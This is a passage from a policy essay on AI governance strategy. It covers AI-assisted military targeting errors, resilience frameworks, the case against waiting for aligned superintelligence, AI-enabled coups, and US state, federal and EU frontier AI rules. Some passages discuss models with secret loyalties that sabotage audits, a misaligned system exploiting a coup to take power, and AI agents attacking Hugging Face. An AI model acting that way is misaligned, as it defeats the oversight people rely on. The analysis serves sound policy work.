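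The role of AI in the strike is still in dispute. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. The investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, so Erfan's headline overstates their findings. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. Petraeus and the developer could both be right, because a person can approve a target without the time or information to question it.

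凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, describes how the error went uncorrected. The US military had identified the site as a military facility years before. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated information, but Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence.

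Palantir might have prevented the strike by making Maven display the age of the evidence behind each target, or by making sure officers knew what the software did not check. But it could not have connected the military's databases without the military's agreement, brought back the staff who had left, or decided how quickly officers should approve targets. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed outdated maps. If the reports about Minab are accurate, the US government had the correct information for about seven years, but it never reached the people who needed it. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the second premise than for any particular danger of AI.

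The Minab strike bears on existential risk because armed forces could make similar mistakes in a nuclear crisis, when an officer who trusted an outdated assessment could do far more damage. Dafoe also warns that autonomous systems might escalate a conflict too fast for people to intervene.

### Adaptation and resilience

The first two premises describe where harm comes from. The third is about what to do, and it needs an account of which capacities would help. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm. People can change which AI capabilities developers create and who gets them, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Or they can adapt, which means reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread to a given set of users. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions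 and building sea walls.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that the first approach will become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Rules that applied above a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps private individuals. Restrictions can also block good uses. For example, a model without information about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

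In their framework, harm develops in five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Adaptation can work at the last three steps. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits what follows. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff, the company can hide their contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise fakes (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). The table shows some measures Bernardi and colleagues suggest for larger risks.

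| Risk | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime | Detect and label AI-made content | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Terrorist hacking of power grids or hospitals | Agree internationally to trace and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and fix weaknesses | Keep backup power and rehearse repairs |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human approval and protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from their posts |

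The measures for hacking are the most convincing, because people already know how to install backup generators and fix software. The last remedy in the table, removing a harmful AI decision-maker, is the least convincing, because it requires a government to have power and independent information that it might have lost.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt, which involves repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. People often use the word for the ability to absorb a shock and recover. The capacity to adapt can be useful in more than one scenario, whereas a law against election deepfakes does little about other risks. For example, a team that collects reports of AI incidents does not need to know in advance whether the next one will involve fraud, a military error or a disobedient agent.

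### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for putting resilience first is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades and under human control. They distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of reorganising companies and institutions around them. They expected organisations to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes could kill people. Their outlook is a detailed version of the general-purpose technology perspective.

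Their argument about policy does not depend entirely on that forecast. People will keep disagreeing about whether to expect superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that assigning probabilities to catastrophe could settle the matter. They therefore preferred policies that would be useful whoever turned out to be right, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and stronger defences. They opposed attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If such a policy failed, society would be unprepared for widespread AI. If it succeeded, a few companies would hold great power, and a fault in one system could affect everyone.

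Later in 2025, they and several forecasters who expected superintelligence within a few years, including Daniel Kokotajlo, listed their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups accepted that AI as capable as humans at essentially everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether such AI was coming soon, and the evidence of 2026 has made that considerably more plausible than it looked in early 2025.

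The case for resilience can survive fast progress, but slow adoption is a less reliable protection than Narayanan and Kapoor hoped. Hospitals and banks may wait years before they trust AI agents with important work, but criminals need nobody's approval and were using such agents widely within months. David Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). So caution about adopting AI can prevent accidents inside an organisation while leaving it exposed to people who are less cautious.

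### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors, began funding resilience on a large scale. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safe because people developed building codes, fire departments, insulated wires and independent testing. He says the company's early team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation still considers alignment critical, but now regards it as "only one part of the puzzle".

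The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants when it announced the programme, which has four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The pandemic work best illustrates the third premise. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would help against many pathogens, whether a terrorist designed them with AI, a laboratory leaked them or they evolved naturally. In cybersecurity, the foundation plans to help organisations that cannot afford strong defences, while large companies pay for their own.

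The third area covers independent evaluation and alignment research, so the programme is not purely broad governance. At least at first, it also omits several dangers that worry Dafoe, including war and authoritarian surveillance. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and a company has an interest in persuading society to adapt to its products. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that society would need better defences even if every AI company meant well. But funding resilience is a poor substitute for making products safer if the donor profits from them.

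### Research as preparation for later decisions

Dafoe thought that much of the capacity worth building consists of people. In his account, research first creates assets, which someone later uses to make an important decision. That person might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. The assets include technical solutions, but also advisers who understand the subject, a shared sense of the danger, and the reputation and contacts that make leaders listen.

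Dafoe contrasted this with a "product model", in which research is valuable for the answers it produces. A vaccine project fits the product model well, because almost everything depends on getting a vaccine. He estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its answers, mostly training people and building a field. He thought the answers made up a larger share of the value in technical AI safety, though still less than half. These are personal guesses, and he gave no data for them. He also expected answers to matter more as particular problems became clearer and more urgent, so the 80 percent figure may well be lower in late 2026, when legislators need workable drafts, than it was in 2020.

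Despite this estimate, Dafoe thought most researchers should still try to produce good research, because that is how they acquire the other assets. Governments similarly choose basic science grants on scientific merit, while partly hoping the funding will also produce trained scientists and new companies.

His main example is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early on that the world would need international control to avoid an arms race. But when governments tried to arrange this in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details nobody could have known in 1913, including relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, the technical steps in making a bomb, the rules of the new United Nations, and the personalities of a few officials.

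The most serious plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Dafoe thought would not have existed without the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, almost stopped it. He also helped convince American leaders that their monopoly would last a long time, and few people could contradict him because he controlled information about nuclear supplies. Bernard Baruch, who presented the proposal to the United Nations, changed it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that a detailed plan written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, but that planning would still prepare experts to help when the time came. These experts would need knowledge of many subjects and access to the people in power.

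The example gives more reason to prepare than to be optimistic. Some of the best-informed people in the world worked on international control, but it failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Better preparation might have corrected Groves's mistake about the monopoly, but it is much less clear that preparation could have overcome the distrust between the two governments.

### Priorities and slow institutions

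One objection to the broad governance strategy is that it sets no priorities, since almost any improvement to a school, court or newspaper makes society a little more resilient. Dafoe himself did not want to fund every problem in social science. The avoidance, defence and remedy framework helps people list threats and measures, but Bernardi and colleagues made no claim about which of their example threats were most likely or which measures would work best.

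The cases from 2026 supply some of the missing priorities. The NCSC's findings support putting repairs to old, neglected systems ahead of research into exotic attacks. Vaid's experiments support testing agents in groups. A donor can also ask whether a project would be useful both if superintelligence arrived in 2028 and if it did not arrive before 2050. Indoor air cleaning and government technical expertise do well on this test. A 20-year programme to retrain workers would do little good if superintelligence arrived in 2028. The test excludes many projects, but it can't determine how much money each project deserves.

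Institutions are also slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the US military put off an intelligence review connected to the school strike in Minab. A separate investigation began in March, but its results have not been published. An organisation that does not learn quickly from such a disaster could repeat it with a more capable system.

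Warnings about AI hacking came early, but many organisations did not act on them in time. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By September attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing flaws at record speed and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations had tolerated weaknesses "for far too long". Three weeks later his agency announced a marked rise in attacks. Help may also be scarce once attacks increase. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026)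 reports that some firms are struggling to keep up, though others disagree.

This objection weakens the case for the strategy but does not defeat it. The evidence for the second premise, that institutions matter, also shows how hard they are to change, since the NCSC's advice was mostly familiar. But slow institutions are also a reason to start early. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release new models in stages, which gives others time to prepare, and that defenders use the most advanced AI while attackers have only older models. If open-weight models are about six months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix flaws first. An organisation that takes a year to update its software loses this advantage. Hurrying is also risky, and Johnson notes that the rush to fix AI-discovered flaws seems to have caused some outages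 in the United States.

### Resilience against superintelligence

Resilience might also fail when people need it most. Backup systems help against an attacker who does limited damage and then moves on. An AI that surpassed humans in science, economics and war, as MIRI expects of a superintelligence, could anticipate the repairs and prevent them. Bernardi and colleagues accept more generally that some risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly. Remedies would then come too late, leaving only avoidance and defence.

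This is a good objection to relying on resilience alone, but a weaker reason to neglect it, because a dangerous AI need not be a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were far from superintelligent, and better defences at their targets could have limited what they did. Stronger security, human control of weapons and power grids, and several independent suppliers of AI would all raise the level of ability a misaligned system needed to take over, and could give people more time to notice that something was wrong. The AI Security Institute's December test suggests that this level has to keep rising, since defences that would stop the models of 2026 might not stop those of 2028.

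Even excellent defences would probably only delay defeat by an AI system far more capable than anything its opponents had. People who think most of the risk comes from such a system have good reason to think that alignment deserves more effort than resilience. They still have some reason to value the delay, if alignment researchers could use it.

### When social systems push back

The last objection, which comes partly from Dafoe, is that much well-meant work on governance might have little lasting effect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours after he joined Google DeepMind, he argued that history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts, because a social system sometimes responds to a push in one direction with an equal push back. His example was Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of being devastated in the Second World War.

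He attributed much of this resistance to military and economic competition. A society can decide to do without a technology, but only until a rival that has adopted it becomes strong enough to interfere. In the 17th century, Japan's rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them to stop making guns. The policy lasted for about 200 years, longer than most countries could have kept it up, because Japan is an island. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. Within a few decades Japan had rebuilt its economy and armed forces on Western lines.

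If Dafoe is right, a country that restricts its military AI while others don't may gain only a few years. Reformers would do better to choose measures that do little harm to a country's competitive position, or that bind all the competitors at once. Defences such as vaccines and secure software meet the first condition, since they make a country stronger. Dafoe also likes the idea of developing safety technology before the danger arrives, as someone could have done by inventing the seat belt before the car. But he doubts this is often possible, because people would have to identify a useful next step that nobody else was pursuing and then predict its consequences.

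Seat belts also show that an invention may not be enough. One reader of Dafoe's essay pointed out that when Ford offered them for $27, only 2 percent of buyers took them, and that most Americans did not wear them until decades after they became compulsory. Inventing the belt earlier might have saved few lives without the laws and habits that made people use it. This supports the broad strategy more than it supports technology alone, but it also shows how long habits can take to change.

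The same pressure affects attempts to make leading developers safer, as Anthropic's continued racing shows. Dafoe, who proposed the broad portfolio, nevertheless chose to work at DeepMind, one of the likeliest builders of superintelligence. He had informally advised two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could help more if he understood the decisions they faced. He also believes that in a crisis much depends on the character and ideas of a few people in the room. This fits his account of the nuclear negotiations, where expertise was useful only to people with access to power. He may be right that he has more influence at DeepMind, but his advice cannot free the company from competitive pressure.

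## Whether other problems can wait for aligned superintelligence

Someone can accept that institutions and defences matter a great deal and still think most of the work on them should wait. If superintelligence is only a few years away, it may soon design vaccines and draft treaties far better than people can. It would then make sense to align the superintelligence first and use it to help with everything else.

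### The argument for waiting

Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on the last chapter, explains that he thought of a discovery as making an answer available sooner than it otherwise would be. Many questions in mathematics and philosophy have no deadline, and later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer them. He therefore advised working first on problems where an early answer matters, such as AI safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggested that an aligned superintelligence could advise leaders on the consequences of major decisions and help them avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

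The argument for waiting considers only two outcomes. Better treaties and health agencies will not matter if a misaligned superintelligence takes over, and people will not need to prepare them in advance if an aligned one can help. Work on anything except alignment therefore seems to achieve little.

The hopeful outcome requires that the system is aligned, that the people who control it use it well, and that the remaining problems are still solvable when it arrives. One reader complained that MacAskill and Moorhouse take alignment for granted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned or controlled. People who want to wait rely on this assumption even more, because they expect the system to do nearly all the remaining work.

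The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, since an aligned system could help a dictator as readily as a health ministry. Well-meaning people can also fail to act on a correct answer. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) gives the example of factory farming, which continues despite a near-consensus among moral philosophers that it is wrong.

People have also used the argument for waiting against alignment research itself. About a decade ago Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. A member of the reading group replied that researchers might not recognise when technical work became possible, and that this point might come too late. Anyone who postpones work on pandemics or coups faces the same difficulty.

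### Early problems and closing opportunities

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research nonprofit Forethought, agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a scientist who searches for new drugs by hand today will mainly help patients who need them before then. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in any period of rapid progress.

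They disagree with the third assumption. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people would still think, learn and negotiate at roughly their usual speed. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Some problems could therefore become urgent before any AI system is good enough to manage them, or before people have learned to trust its advice.

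Opportunities can also disappear while a problem is still distant. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these norms could influence how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Political leaders and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so well before superintelligence exists, voters and boards may choose the people who will direct it.

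AI researchers have influence because companies need them, but they will probably lose it once AI does most of the research. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes a coalition of researchers who would agree in advance to refuse work for companies or governments that cross red lines. Such a threat can work, but it would not necessarily make a company more careful. OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in 2023 to bring back Altman.

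Some agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. They think a country would value a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources more than a 20 percent chance of getting everything. This is true if additional resources matter less to a country the more it already has. For example, if value rises with the square root of resources, the guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, of the value of everything, while the gamble is worth 0.2. Once one country has built superintelligence, it has much less reason to share.

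Overconfidence could prevent such a deal. Under the same square-root rule, a country that gives itself a probability p of winning will accept a guaranteed share only if it is at least p². If both countries put their own chances at 70 percent, each demands 49 percent, and a deal is barely possible. At 75 percent, each demands about 56 percent, and no division satisfies both. Even if both sides wanted a deal, there might be nobody strong enough to hold the winner to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they hope AI will help.

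### An AI-assisted pandemic

If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, an aligned superintelligence might design a vaccine within hours, but people would still have to test, approve, manufacture and deliver it. Approval can involve delays that a better vaccine would not shorten. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have been partly responsible.

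How much risk waiting adds depends on when aligned superintelligence arrives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic AI-assisted pandemic, and that preparations take two years and then halve the annual risk. The table shows the total risk before superintelligence arrives, for one arrival date close to Patel's forecast and one close to Erdil's.

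| Superintelligence arrives | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| In 4 years | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| In 14 years | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Preparation removes about a quarter of the risk even on the short timetable. The calculation probably understates the value of preparation, because it assumes that the danger ends when superintelligence arrives and that the annual risk stays constant. If AI makes dangerous biology easier every year, more of the risk falls in the later years, after the preparations are finished.

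It is reasonable to wait on laboratory work that AI will soon do much faster, such as a manual search for antiviral drugs. Waiting is unreasonable for cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and emergency rules for approving vaccines, because these take time to put in place and an AI adviser could do more with them if they already existed.

### A small group seizing power

The argument for waiting fails most clearly when the danger is a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) identifies three developments that could make a coup easier, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. AI systems might obey a particular leader instead of an institution. They might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or developing weapons.

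People could stage a coup with the help of AI that falls short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human coup to come before that of an AI takeover, because it would be easier for an AI system to help people who already had some power than to start with none. If the plotters succeeded, they would control whatever superintelligence came later. Better alignment could strengthen their position, since the system would do what they wanted.

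Restrictions on power are also easier to agree on early. Today almost everyone in the United States might support rules that stop one person from taking complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain power, those people will have more reason to resist such rules.

Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that security rules restrict even senior executives' access, and that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. It also wants independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties and test whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit. A model's refusals offer little protection if its owners can secretly train them away, so security and auditing probably matter more than the rules written for the model.

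Much of this work would take place at the leading AI companies, but it differs from making their models obedient. A donor who follows the developer-focused strategy should ask who can give the models orders and who can check them. Combining all frontier development in a single project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it could also help a few people seize power.

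Even someone who worries only about misaligned AI has reason to prevent coups. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use humans to control those systems. A misaligned system could use the coup attempt to take power for itself.

### Rules for resources in space

Rules for space may be needed before aligned superintelligence arrives, even though nobody is about to settle another star system and a wiser civilisation might divide the galaxy more fairly than today's diplomats would. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that built self-replicating industry in space could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one without attacking anybody.

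Early rules can last a long time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still in force, almost unchanged. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that early American dominance in satellites and their governance gave private companies lasting advantages. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* says the current competition rests on "an outdated legal foundation", with the Moon's south pole a focus of rivalry between the United States and China.

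It is less clear that important decisions about space will be made soon. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, but they relied mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. Forethought is much less confident about space governance than about its other proposed projects, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion.

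Control over launches could become important sooner. In a podcast episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX might give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. They also discussed whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space, and whether dominance there could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expected the United States to build the capability to break deterrence but hold back from using it. A treaty would offer little protection against a country with that much control over launches, because other countries would have few ways to enforce it in space.

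Deciding in detail how to divide space resources can wait, but only if nobody claims them first. A temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system would give people time to consult superintelligence. Governments could also write rules that take effect later, for example when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Forethought thinks negotiators might add a clause on travel beyond the solar system to a new treaty with little resistance, because the subject seems remote. A few specialists working on such clauses would be worth their modest cost, but a large programme would be hard to justify while pandemics and coups are more urgent.

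### Progress without superintelligence

The argument for waiting can make the choice look like one between superintelligence and a world that stays roughly as it is. In his simplest model, Bostrom compares an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 years if people develop it safely and it prevents ageing. If x is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, developing it increases life expectancy when

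(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97 percent.

This limit depends on how long people could live without superintelligence. If less general AI improved medicine enough to give people 80 more years, the limit would fall only to 94 percent, and if it gave them 700 years, to 50 percent. Bostrom also considers longer lives without advanced AI, and his more detailed models often favour a pause of months or years before full deployment. He notes in the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, so humanity should not treat his 97 percent as an acceptable level of extinction risk once future generations count.

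People could also use less general AI to improve their judgement and cooperation. Forethought proposes tools that it thinks developers could build with models close to today's. One would score public figures on their past predictions. Another would check whether a country was complying with an arms agreement without revealing its secrets to rivals.

There is some evidence that AI can help people reason. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a system that can do this may also be able to persuade people of false claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to govern it well.

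Companies won't stop at less general AI just because it is useful. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers a plan to develop human-level AI, pause, and use it to work on the remaining problems. It warns that AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, because trainers cannot easily judge philosophical answers. Superintelligence might then arrive before the human-level AI had solved those problems. A commenter replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem humans could. That may be true, but it would still need enough time, and someone would have to be able to enforce the pause.

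### Measures worth starting now

According to the same essay, ordinary research is unlikely to settle questions such as the moral status of AI within a decade, since philosophers have made little progress on similar questions in 300 years. This is a good reason not to spend most of a limited budget seeking final answers now. Governments may still have to make some decisions before the answers arrive, but they can avoid making them permanent.

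Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless lawmakers renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The member countries started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Similar terms would suit early rules on AI rights and space resources, because people expect to understand these subjects better later. Expiry dates would suit protections against coups less well, because a leader who wanted more power could let the protections expire.

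Governments also need to be able to use good advice when it becomes available. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse found that British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Officials can change procurement rules, arrange secure access and train staff before superintelligence arrives. These preparations would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Without them, a government might be unable to use an aligned superintelligence for months after it became available.

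The argument for waiting is weakest for measures that must be in place before superintelligence can help. These are physical defences against pandemics, limits on who can command powerful AI, and governments' ability to use its advice. International agreements to share power also qualify, but only if negotiators can find a way to enforce them. Most of the detailed research that AI will soon do better can wait.

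## Public rules aimed at a few companies

Limits on who can command powerful AI would have to bind the companies that build it, and a company can ignore a donor or an evaluator more easily than a law. People who expect most of the danger to come from a few developers may therefore need public institutions as much as those who expect it to come from many sources.

Each strategy combines two separate choices. The first is whether to change the conduct of a few developers or of many people and organisations. The second is whether to work through direct relationships, such as grants, jobs and contracts, or through public institutions, such as legislatures, regulators and courts.

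| | Direct relationships | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers | METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic | California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks |
| Many actors | The OpenAI Foundation plans to help poorly defended organisations with cybersecurity | The European Union regulates AI used in hiring, whoever made it |

Much of the political argument in 2026 was about the top-right cell, in which governments regulate a handful of companies. Debates about strategy tend to compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right one instead.

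### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. It is weaker than a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Each company writes its own framework, so a weak one can be legal. But the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks or misrepresents its framework, which makes it harder for companies to quietly drop a safety promise.

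New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
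| Main requirements | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit |

The Illinois audits address the main weakness of SB 53 by having someone outside the company check its work. They may come too late if people with short forecasts are right. Kokotajlo, for example, expects superintelligence in 2027. The revenue threshold also means that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would escape the strictest duties.

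New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, 2026). Lawsuits may worry companies more. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

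### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act combines rules for uses of AI with rules for the most capable models. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, such as hiring and lending. These rules apply to small firms as well as large ones. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have separate duties. By default, this category includes any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train.

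Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required these developers to test their models against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and their hardware, and report serious incidents without undue delay (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

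For now, Europe's rules for a few developers are more fully in force than its rules for everyone else. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus took effect in the summer of 2026 and postponed most of the requirements for high-risk uses from that August to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did not change the duties for the most capable models.

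Constantin complains that Amodei called for third-party checks in September without mentioning that much of what he described was already binding in Europe. The complaint is fair for testing and incident reports, but the Act does not require companies to give outside evaluators desks and laptops, or to limit how fast they improve their models.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the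 models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the other three layers.

The companies set dates only in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), that the "critical areas" the controls must cover are not yet fully defined. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor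 before anyone had decided what the auditor should examine.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open turning the measures into law later. The six signatories do not include Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison, or any Chinese company.

Outsiders know even less about the federal government's own reviews of frontier models, which follow a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential in September. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei had wanted the order to require testing for hacking, biological weapons,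 loss of control and automated AI research.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving the government powers over frontier AI, but none of their bills is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

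Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government this power to block models but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, around the end of 2028 if Congress passed it in mid-2027.

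The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will control both houses, as Parekh (2026) points out in the technology newsletter *AI*, but Trump can still veto a bill. His administration has instead proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's database entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted that proposal without adding federal duties, American developers would have fewer obligations than they have today.

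Amodei sides with the states. He wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### Amodei's plan for pacing AI

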